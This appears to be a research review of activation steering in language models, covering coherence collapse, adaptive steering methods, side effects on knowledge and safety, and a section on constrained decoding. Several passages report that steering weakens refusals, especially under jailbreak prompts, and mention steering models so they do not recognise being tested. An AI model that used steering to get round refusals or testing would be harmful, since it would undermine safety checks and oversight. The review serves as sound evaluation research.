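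Izawa and colleagues added and subtracted vectors for six personas in two models. Coherence consistently collapsed at smaller strengths and fell more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Adding a vector moves an activation as far as subtracting it at the same strength, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Their explanation is that suppression moves the model back towards its usual way of writing, while amplification moves it towards text it would rarely produce.

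Some of this difference may come from the scoring. The coherence score used by Izawa and colleagues penalizes invented facts, and one of the six personas, "hallucination", consists of inventing facts, so successful steering towards it lowers the score by definition. But the difference also appeared for "humorous" and "passionate", where this problem is much smaller. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Like MMLU, it gave little warning of the collapse, because its scores declined only modestly and coherence collapsed at smaller strengths.

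### Why strong steering breaks the text

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Suppose an activation has length 100 and is perpendicular to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 100 turns the activation by 45 degrees and increases its length to 141. Doubling the added vector turns it by only 18 degrees more but increases its length to 224. If the activation had length 50 instead, adding the vector of length 100 would turn it by 63 degrees. The same α can therefore change the activation's direction much more at one token than at another.

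In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the change in an activation's direction or the change in its length matters. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four text datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes given only the direction of an activation did almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. This suggests that direction carries nearly all the information about the concept that a linear probe can read.

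To see what length does, they fixed the direction and varied the length separately:

y = βr(γs + √(1−γ²) u)

Here r is the activation's original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the rest of the activation, with s and u both of length 1. The number γ sets how closely the result points along s, and β stretches or shrinks it. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, stretching the activation by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every run. That was the largest stretch tested, so the best value may be higher. Modest stretching reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept. The perplexity figures come from existing Wikipedia passages, so they measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary prose but not how well it writes.

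Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale each activation to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step. The next step therefore receives practically the same numbers whatever β is. This casts doubt on Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. Length does affect how much later layers can change the activation, because whatever they add is smaller relative to a longer vector. Stretching may help by diluting what those layers compute from an unusual input.

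The rescaling also explains why extremely strong steering produces text that is irrelevant to the context. When αv is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled result is almost the same vector at every position, regardless of the text, so the next step gets very little information about the context.

Another possible mechanism is the attention cache, which stores results from earlier tokens that can remain after steering stops. The vector added at a new token's position affects that token, and so does every earlier steered position it attends to. In a long conversation, steered positions can make up a growing share of the context.

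Several results fit this account. Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply, so when a reply broke down later, the cause must have been either the stored activations or the odd words already generated. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect, as we would expect if early steering persists.

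Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured the effect over whole conversations. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be a dismissive assistant, steered it towards compassion, and had an unsteered copy play a distressed user for ten turns. With a constant vector, coherence declined as the conversation went on, but it held up in five-turn conversations where they steered an assistant to admit its mistakes. In both settings, the assistant repeated itself across turns more with the constant vector than with the other steering methods they tried.

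None of these experiments separates the effect of the cached activations from the effect of the steered text, which also stays in the context and could cause repetition by itself. A direct test would have the model continue the same steered text twice, once from the cached activations and once after recomputing them with steering off.

### Whether better methods avoid the damage

One objection to all these results is that the faults they show come from a crude method, not from steering itself. Adding a fixed multiple of a vector to the residual stream at every token is simple, but it also steers tokens that don't need it. Newer methods are more selective about where, when or how strongly to steer.

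Izawa and colleagues looked for a better place to steer. An attention step adds up the outputs of several heads that work in parallel. The team computed a persona vector at the output of the whole step and measured each head's contribution to it with a dot product. In both main models, three heads in a single layer stood out for all six personas. The team called these style modulation heads and steered only them.

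To compare steering locations, they calculated the average trait score attainable while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For "humorous" in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the residual stream after the feed-forward step scored 17.8, and steering the three heads scored 60.7. The heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involved amplifying harmful traits in Llama. For hallucination in Llama, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, and steering the heads scored 38.5. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to target. Still, each comparison used the same model, persona and judge, so much of the damage from the ordinary method came from where it steered.

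Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, limit the amount of steering instead. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired and reduce them to a few dimensions. They then measure how far a new activation lies from these using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a shift as larger if it is in a direction in which natural activations vary little. At each layer and token, the method picks the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95% of the natural ones. If no α does, it picks the one that comes closest. Both cases reduce to a quadratic equation, so the calculation is fast.

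Vogels and colleagues tested the method on open-ended writing with six models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of failing replies that steering fixes, and it is negative when steering does more harm than good. In-Distribution Steering averaged about 0.55, and a constant α of 1 averaged 0.32. Average perplexity was slightly higher with In-Distribution Steering (4.7 against 4.3). The improvement is worth that increase, but the comparison included only two constant strengths, 1 and 1.5. In the one model for which they report average strengths, In-Distribution Steering also steered harder overall than the constant vector, so some of its advantage may come from stronger steering. On the refusal task in that model, the constant vector did as well (0.93 against 0.92) at lower perplexity.

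The same paper attributes collapse to excessive strength, citing MERA, a rival method that sets α according to how far a probe's reading falls short of a threshold. But average strength evidently doesn't determine whether text collapses. On the refusal task, MERA's average strength was 0.28 and its text had a perplexity of 18, while on another task its average strength was 0.27 and the perplexity was only 6.1, almost the same as for In-Distribution Steering.

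Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, decides separately for each token whether to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a probe at each layer to estimate the probability g that an activation comes from undesirable text. They then mix the two versions of the activation:

new activation = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

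DSAS works with any steering vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, a constant vector reduced a toxicity score from 29% to 14%, and adding DSAS brought it down to 10%. The steered model's MMLU accuracy was 73% with or without DSAS, about one point below the unsteered model's.

These figures show that DSAS mostly leaves harmless text alone. They are weaker evidence about the text it does steer, because perplexity was measured on Wikipedia sentences, where g should stay near zero. The same paper also demonstrates steering a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model wrote about computer code under the constant vector but continued the tale under DSAS, even at twice the strength. Given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, DSAS with the same vector produced a garbled sentence that didn't mention bananas and had the monkey living in a text file.

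Vu and Nguyen steer by rotating activations instead of adding a vector to them. They choose a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and the main axis along which that direction varies between layers. They rotate each activation's component in this plane to a chosen angle, keeping the component's length fixed. This moves the activation by at most twice that length, whatever the angle, whereas adding αv can move it any distance. An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point towards the behaviour.

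They used both versions to steer refusal in six models. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle. Two models with about 3 billion parameters wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, including fragments of refusals in other languages. The adaptive version brought perplexity much closer to normal, but one of the small models still lost accuracy on standard tests at about a third of the angles. Each of those tests had only 100 questions, so small losses in the other models would be hard to detect.

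Herbster and colleagues developed two methods that steer only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. They train a classifier to separate, for example, honest replies from dishonest ones, then steer along the classifier's direction and use its decision boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every token on the dishonest side to the same point well inside the honest side. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP), at its basic setting, reflects each of those tokens across the boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 4, StTP moves a token from −0.1 to 4, while StMP moves it only to 0.1.

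This difference explains why StTP lowered scores on three tests of general ability when it steered Llama towards honesty. In that model, activations on neutral text lay close to the line or below it, so StTP made large changes to text that was neither honest nor dishonest. In the other cases, StTP preserved the scores nearly as well as StMP, which preserved them best. The constant vector lowered them even at its best setting. In long conversations, StTP and StMP both kept the text coherent, and StMP produced the least repetition.

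All three methods also restored most of the honesty that a malicious system prompt had suppressed, with coherence scores of 87 to 89. Coherence was high partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, honest model. The ability tests and long conversations are stronger evidence because they weren't used to choose the settings.

The objection is therefore largely right about constant vectors. Much of the benefit of the adaptive methods comes from steering fewer tokens or steering them less, so their results are weaker evidence that a token can be steered strongly without harm. In the DSAS experiments, model abilities still dropped sharply at high strengths.

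### Whether the usable range narrows in larger models

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that steering methods may not improve as fast as models do. A capable model may detect and correct the odd text that weak steering produces, while strong steering makes the text incoherent. The post predicts that the range of usable strengths will shrink as models improve, until no strength works. This would matter for safety testing, where researchers use steering to stop models from recognizing that they are being tested.

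The post describes a small experiment that Claude ran on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude asked them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and used a steering vector to push them toward answering "owl". It built the vector from the difference in activations between the words "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. It also tested the same steering on five simple coding problems. As steering strength increased, the smaller models gave the wrong answer while they still had some coding ability, but the larger ones became incoherent first. Results for the three smaller models showed a similar trend on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

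This is very thin evidence. The experiment covered one family of models and three facts, and it tested the larger models on only one of the questions. With five coding problems, a single failure changes the score by 20 percentage points. A vector from one pair of words may represent the word "owl" better than the belief that a caracara is an owl. The experiment also counted replies that contained the word, so a reply denying that the bird was an owl would count too.

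According to the post, its method worked worse than expected and better experiments are needed. A commenter suggests that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly. If so, steering a model toward false facts would be unusually hard, and the result would be weak evidence about steering its tone or its willingness to refuse. Bas and Novak's poor results for public figures are consistent with this explanation, since steering there also had to change what the model says about the world.

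Studies of other behaviours don't show the usable range narrowing as models get larger. In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, only the smallest models became incoherent. Cao and colleagues applied vectors from retrained models to three sizes of Qwen3.5 at α = 3. Replies were both coherent and harmful 18% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 20% with 9 billion and 23% with 27 billion. Herbster and colleagues steered a model with 70 billion parameters and kept it coherent. But none of these studies measured the width of the usable range at several sizes with equivalent vectors and layers, so a slower narrowing is still possible.

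### How to read a strength sweep

A sweep scored by a judge model can locate the strength at which one vector, at one layer of one model, begins to visibly break the text. Scores can be compared fairly safely within a sweep, because the judge and its instructions stay the same, but not between studies, because "coherence" means different things in each. Herbster and colleagues had their judge score grammar, structure and fluency. Cao and colleagues had theirs score whether the reply made sense as an answer, explicitly ignoring whether it was true. Izawa and colleagues also counted invented facts against a reply. A fluent but false reply should therefore score high with the first two judges and low with the third, if the third judge detects the error.

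The trait score can also be misleading. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have preferred exaggerated replies because the trait is easier to detect in them. They also found that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting. A model that is losing coherence also makes false statements, so some of that increase may reflect lost coherence rather than successful steering.

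A mean coherence of 50 could describe replies that are all mediocre or an even mix of perfect and unreadable ones. The share of replies below a threshold, which Cao and colleagues report, is more informative. It would also help to repeat each sweep with random vectors of the same norm. If these made the text incoherent at the same strength, the cause would be the size of the push, and a more accurate vector would not help.

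Even inside the usable range, a reply that reads well may come from a model that has lost facts or skills.

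## Wider tests for lost facts, skills and safety behaviour

Herbster and colleagues used their StTP method to steer Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. The steered model's MMLU accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, although their judge still gave its replies 87 out of 100 for coherence.

Finding such losses requires testing what the steering was not meant to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses "specificity" for how well an intervention leaves everything but its target alone, and distinguishes three kinds. Suppose the aim is to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. General specificity means the model stays fluent and does unrelated tasks as well as before. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour, which here is refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means it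 keeps that behaviour when the inputs change, for instance when someone adds a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training.

The paper lists 12 earlier works on steering. Eight tested general specificity in some form, two tested control specificity at least partly, and none tested robust specificity.

### Methods that passed the standard checks

Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four add a vector to the activations. The fifth computes a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts part of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the resulting direction from the activations. The data for every method included harmful requests, so that steering would preserve justified refusals.

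These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a difference-of-means vector:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound harmful | 84% | 92% |
| The same, on a harder set from another source | 43% | 58% |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 45% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

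Earlier work left out the test in the last row. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. Without a jailbreak, safety never fell by more than 10 points, and in most cases the change was not significant.

The one clear failure on the general tests came from a vector trained directly to make the desired replies more likely, which cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and roughly quadrupled its perplexity. Goyal and Daumé count no other general loss as statistically significant, not even the seven-point MMLU drop in the table. But with 500 questions per test, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real loss of 5 points would often go undetected.

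The same pattern appeared with a second behaviour, answering from a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. One text said that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of following such texts from 35% to between 52% and 57%, depending on the method. With no text, the steered model's accuracy stayed within 6 points of the original 49%. When the text gave a related but irrelevant fact, such as Kentucky's win in another year, the unsteered model answered correctly 46% of the time and the steered versions only 21% to 25%. Qwen's accuracy on this test fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

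Perplexity was a poor guide here too. One method raised Qwen's perplexity from about 4 to 15 and left its MMLU score practically unchanged.

### Why changed inputs exposed the damage

To explain the jailbreak results, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations for different kinds of request. Harmful requests that included a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did.

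As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever an activation scores above 0 along some direction. An openly harmful request scores 5, a harmless one that sounds harmful scores 1, and a harmful one disguised by a jailbreak also scores 1. Steering that subtracts 2 lowers the openly harmful request to 3, so the model still refuses it, but lowers the other two to −1, so the model answers both. In this example, any steering strong enough to stop the mistaken refusal of the harmless request also lets the disguised one through. This fits the finding that the methods with the largest gains often had the largest losses under jailbreaks.

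The plot shows only two dimensions of one layer, so it illustrates this explanation without testing it. A better test would check whether a request's position before steering predicts whether the steered model answers it.

The control check was also easier to pass than it looks, because Goyal and Daumé had already tuned the methods to do well on it. They chose each steering strength to maximize the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with plainly harmful ones. The choice of training examples may similarly explain the basketball errors. Each example had either a text to follow or no text, so a vector that makes the model follow any text it is given would work for both kinds.

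### Better logic, worse facts

In some cases the loss follows from what the steering is for. Language models tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. If everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert, but models often call this valid argument invalid. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to correct the bias in six Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained small networks to predict â, the activation that the model would have if letters replaced the content words ("All A are B"). They then blended this into the model's own activation:

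h' = (1 − α)h + αâ

Here α is a share between 0 and 1 that increases along the argument up to a chosen maximum. The best maximum was about 0.4 to 0.6.

Their main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the bias. The bias is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. In English, the average score rose from 58 to 97 out of 100. Perplexity on web text rose by no more than 5% at the best strengths, and by more than 10% only at α = 0.8 and above.

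On a multilingual version of MMLU, steering sharply lowered scores in factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history. It also lowered scores in formal logic and abstract algebra on average, though by less, so the improvement on the short arguments didn't carry over to MMLU's logic questions.

The improvement may come from the small networks classifying the arguments, rather than from better logic in the model. The training pulls â towards abstract arguments with the same validity and pushes it away from those with the opposite validity, so the networks learn to tell valid arguments from invalid ones and can write the result into the residual stream. The steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate on arguments with content than the unsteered models were on purely abstract ones, which is hard to explain if steering only removed the content. The data also contain only 24 logical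 forms, so every form in the test almost certainly appeared in training.

The factual losses are easier to explain. At α = 0.5, half of the activation at the last token comes from a prediction designed to leave out what the words refer to, and the model needs that information to answer a geography question. Maraia and colleagues suggest turning the steering off for such questions, which would work if the software could recognize them.

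### Steering for truthfulness

Steering meant to make a model more honest can also make it less accurate. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts its own stated beliefs. A model can score well on MASK even if those beliefs are wrong.

| Steering of Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | MMLU | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
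| None | 54% | 82% | 94 |
| Constant vector | 77% | about 69% | 89 |
| StTP | 81% | 66% | 87 |
| StMP | 76% | 79% | 89 |

The coherence scores come from replies given under a system prompt that told the model to deceive. All three methods scored almost the same on coherence, but their MMLU losses ranged from 3 to 16 points. Someone who compared StMP and the constant vector only on honesty and coherence would have chosen the constant vector, which lost about 10 more points on MMLU.

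Another common test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little, so researchers often multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The product can still rise when answers become less informative. If truthful answers rise from 60% to 80% and informative ones fall from 90% to 76%, the product rises by 13%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a gain of that size from adding a vector, along with a noticeable drop in informativeness. Two methods based on control theory scored highly without the drop.

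Some studies report more truthful answers with no visible loss of other abilities. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), a vector and classifier built from TruthfulQA also improved Llama 2 7B's results on two sets of ordinary factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This is good evidence that truthfulness steering need not damage factual knowledge, although the questions were multiple-choice, so the model did not have to produce the facts itself. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports more truthful answers from two small models, with general test scores close to normal. However, it used only 81 TruthfulQA questions, including some that were used to compute the vector.

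"Truthfulness" also covers several behaviours, and one can improve while another gets worse. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statements that contradict a supplied text from claims that neither the text nor the training data supports. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods substantially reduced unsupported claims, but only one of them also reduced contradictions of the text. The other increased them.

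### Changes outside the ability tests

Siu and colleagues ran five steering methods on three models and measured the side effects with 18 datasets. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, so a reasoning test alone would have missed nearly all of the side effects. Scores for social behaviours (such as flattering the user) and for moral and political judgements moved by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, and the shift ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, depending on the model.

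They had already discarded settings that moved the model far from its natural distribution, meaning an average KL divergence above 0.1 at the first token of replies to ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. But the filter covers only the first token of ordinary replies, so larger shifts could still occur later in a reply or on unusual prompts.

Steering can also change safety behaviour unintentionally. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal can weaken a model's refusals.

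In the widest survey, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, at strengths that kept the text readable. A judge scored every reply on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from what the vectors represent.

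The thirty side effects overlap, though. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A vector that makes a model take more initiative also makes it explain more and write less concisely, and the judge counts each of these as a separate effect. When Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged.

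### Two explanations for side effects

One explanation is that a single direction carries several meanings. Siu and colleagues suggest this is due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 2 units along the other. Siu and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation.

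Overlap between directions doesn't fully explain side effects. Li and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety, strongly in five of six models. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that overlap and the effect on refusals in their models. Across all behaviours, their best measure of overlap explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Side effects are also often asymmetric, which a symmetric measure like overlap can't capture. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

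The other explanation is nonlinear interaction, meaning that a vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to. The refusal threshold is a simple case, because the same push of 2 units leaves the answer to one request unchanged and reverses the answer to another.

A purely linear system can produce asymmetric side effects, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the one in which the behaviour shows up, so asymmetry doesn't prove nonlinearity. Ong and colleagues used this difference to forecast side effects without steering. They fitted a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one and a linear probe r for each behaviour, then predicted the effect of vector v as the dot product of Wv and r. For the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Scores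 also changed almost linearly with steering strength. A linear account is therefore fairly useful at moderate strengths, although the forecasts left most of the variation unexplained. The evidence for nonlinearity is stronger when the inputs change, as in the jailbreak tests.

### What a battery of tests can find

Even a list of 67 behaviours covers only those that somebody thought to include. Ong and colleagues also needed six sets of prompts, from coding requests to messages from upset customers, because a side effect is visible only on prompts where the behaviour could occur. Their design could not detect changes smaller than about 0.1 on the four-point scale.

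A failed test is good evidence that a steered model has lost something, but passing shows only how it handles inputs like those in the test. If the model makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen questions of some kind, its error rate on that kind of question is probably below 0.6%, but its error rate on other kinds could be much higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the loss of safety grew from 4 points to 28 when a jailbreak was added to the harmful requests.

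## Comparisons of free and constrained decoding

A mask changes only which tokens the model can choose, so an experimenter can run one model on the same prompt with and without it and attribute any difference in accuracy to the mask. But the early experiments on constrained decoding changed the prompt along with the mask, and sometimes the order of reasoning and answer too. Since 2024 researchers have disagreed about which of these changes lowered accuracy.

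### The first experiments and the reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, under four conditions: answering freely, answering freely and then converting the answer to a format, following a written instruction to use a format such as JSON, and running in JSON mode, where software forces valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

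One of the reasoning tasks was to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply, so it answered without reasoning first. Software that forces the reasoning field to come first would prevent this. In a newer mode that enforces an exact schema (a specification of the fields and their types), GPT-4o mini scored 86% on this task, compared with 83% in free text. On GSM8K, it scored 92% with the schema and 95% in free text.

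Some of the largest losses involved no mask. Adding a schema to the written instruction cut Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K accuracy from 87% to 23%. About 60% of its JSON replies were malformed, so most of that loss probably came from formatting errors rather than arithmetic errors. Malformed output doesn't explain Llama's loss on the last-letter task, where its JSON was almost always well formed but its accuracy was still 38 points lower than in free text.

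In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured generation. Critics argued that the constrained and unconstrained runs weren't comparable. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues later found clear mistakes in the prompts. One prompt listed seven options, A to G, with an instruction to choose from "these four". Some worked examples for a puzzle about swapping objects came from a test about stereotypes. Such mistakes make the scores unreliable, but they bias the comparison only if they lower scores more in some set-ups than in others.

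### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models (models whose weights are public) a prompt that requested a format, first without a mask and then with one. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The format had a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, test and format, and in 36 of these the effect was present without the mask.

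The mask had a larger effect in some settings. On competition mathematics in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when only asked for JSON and 11.0 when the mask was also applied.

*The Format Tax* also covers writing quality. Asking Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered a judge's score from 51.5 to 37.8. Removing the markup before judging recovered less than four points, so most of the loss was in the prose. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards, the score for the prose fell by only 2.5 points.

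Other experiments differ on how much accuracy is lost by requesting a format and how much by enforcing it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen scored only 27% in an early run because its reasoning was cut short. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In the largest of these comparisons, requesting a format usually lowers accuracy more than enforcing it, but this evidently does not hold for every model.

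### Wrong answers in a valid format

Very small models have the least capacity to spare for formatting. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each on 1,000 short problems covering arithmetic, logic, last-letter tasks, object tracking and tool calls. Ray asked for JSON without enforcing it in one set-up, and enforced a schema that allowed only the answer in another.

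| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that can read only valid JSON loses just one point of accuracy here, because many of the correct answers in the first column were in malformed replies. The kind of error changes more than the accuracy does. Software can detect a malformed reply and retry, but it will act on a wrong answer in a valid format.

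Ray's second experiment used 200 calendar requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every reply was valid in both set-ups, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In 102 of the 104 incorrect replies, only the duration was wrong. One listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

A mask that blocks only invalid replies can't explain this loss. Without the mask, 91.5% of replies were already both valid and correct, and blocking other replies can't make those less likely if the prompt and sampling settings stay the same. Perhaps the mask was stricter than the validity check, for instance by fixing the order of the fields or forbidding line breaks that the model normally writes. The prompts or software settings may also have differed. The same question applies to the object-tracking problems in the first experiment, where valid and correct replies fell from 29% to 16.5%.

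Ray measures the prompt, schema and software as one system, which is useful to someone deploying such a system but doesn't isolate the mask's effect. The results also varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under the schema because it followed the written request so poorly, and its accuracy depended on which software enforced the schema. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

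### Three kinds of constraint with matched prompts

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied what the mask enforced. A format constraint required valid JSON but allowed any text as the answer. A validity constraint also limited the answer itself, for instance to exactly four letters when the problem had four names. A reasoning constraint fixed the opening words of the reasoning trace. Ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, extracted answers in one of the setups.

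The format constraint made little difference to accuracy when it applied only to the final answer and left the reasoning free. On the last-letter task, it changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Qwen3.5-2B, gained 13 points, probably because it often failed to write valid JSON without the constraint.

Some gains were very large when the whole reply had to be JSON. With format and validity constraints together, Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 87%. But without constraints, only 0.2% of its replies passed the parser, and the scoring rejected even correct JSON if the model put it in a Markdown code block. Much of this gain may therefore come from strict scoring.

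The largest gain from the validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task. Its accuracy was 53.6% both without a mask and with the format constraint, and 71.0% with the validity constraint. The validity constraint corrected errors made in going from the reasoning to the answer. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". Requiring four letters produced "oyaa".

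This is a real improvement, but the mask contains information about the answer that the unmasked model had to infer from the question. A fairer comparison would include the required length in the prompt, or resample the unmasked model whenever its answer had the wrong length.

The reasoning constraint forced traces to begin with "Let's think step by step", which amounts to a prefill. On GSM8K, this added about two points for the two smallest models and less than one for the others. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, three models improved by one to two and a half points, while Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 62.2% to 55.6%, equivalent to two of the 30 problems.

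A smaller experiment used a mask to forbid the model's preferred word. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points in four models, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% in Qwen3.5-4B. The models could still usually express the same judgement in other words. Part of the loss may come from the choice of substitutes, since a review can be negative without being "Disappointing".

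### Reasoning first and constraining the answer

A gap remained between reasoning inside a JSON field and reasoning freely before a JSON answer. These are the October study's results with format and validity constraints on in both cases:

| Model | GSM8K, all in JSON | GSM8K, free reasoning first | Last letters, all in JSON | Last letters, free reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 76% | 10% | 65% |
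| SmolLM3-3B | 77% | 83% | 0.2% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 78% | 2% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 91% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 94% | 89% | 93% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt, because asking for reasoning inside JSON changes what the model writes. Reply lengths on the last-letter task support this. Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when everything had to be in JSON and 157 when it reasoned freely first. But the smaller models' unmasked JSON was often unreadable, so for them the experiment can't cleanly separate the prompt's effect from the mask's.

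The free-reasoning method is In-Writing, the remedy from *Thinking Before Constraining* that switches on the mask at a trigger token. When an opening brace also counted as a trigger, it could switch on the mask in the middle of the reasoning, and GSM8K accuracy fell by more than 30% compared with using only the end-of-reply marker. The final answer adds 5 to 20 tokens.

With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues report 77.9% for In-Writing, 66.2% for free text and 48.9% for constrained decoding. The last figure and its spread between prompts match those that Tam and colleagues report when the prompt requested a schema but nothing enforced it, so the figure may not measure constrained decoding.

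In-Writing's gain over free text comes from extracting the answer, not from better reasoning, because both methods use the same reasoning traces. On the object-swapping puzzle, Llama scored 1% with free text, far below random guessing, because the scoring program often couldn't find the chosen letter. With In-Writing, it scored 39%. In one reply, the model correctly concluded that Bob was dancing with Helga, and the mask made it add that this was option A.

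Ray found a similar advantage in a small test of four models, with 20 examples per kind of problem for each model. Accuracy was 40.7% when the models reasoned first and formatted their answers afterwards, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasoning, and 26.8% with an answer-only schema.

### What the matched comparisons settle

Matched comparisons show that applying a format mask after free reasoning has little effect on accuracy in most open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and can make the answer easier to extract. Much of the loss from structured output occurs before any mask is applied. Masking a whole reply can still be harmful, as it was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the loss was 25 points.

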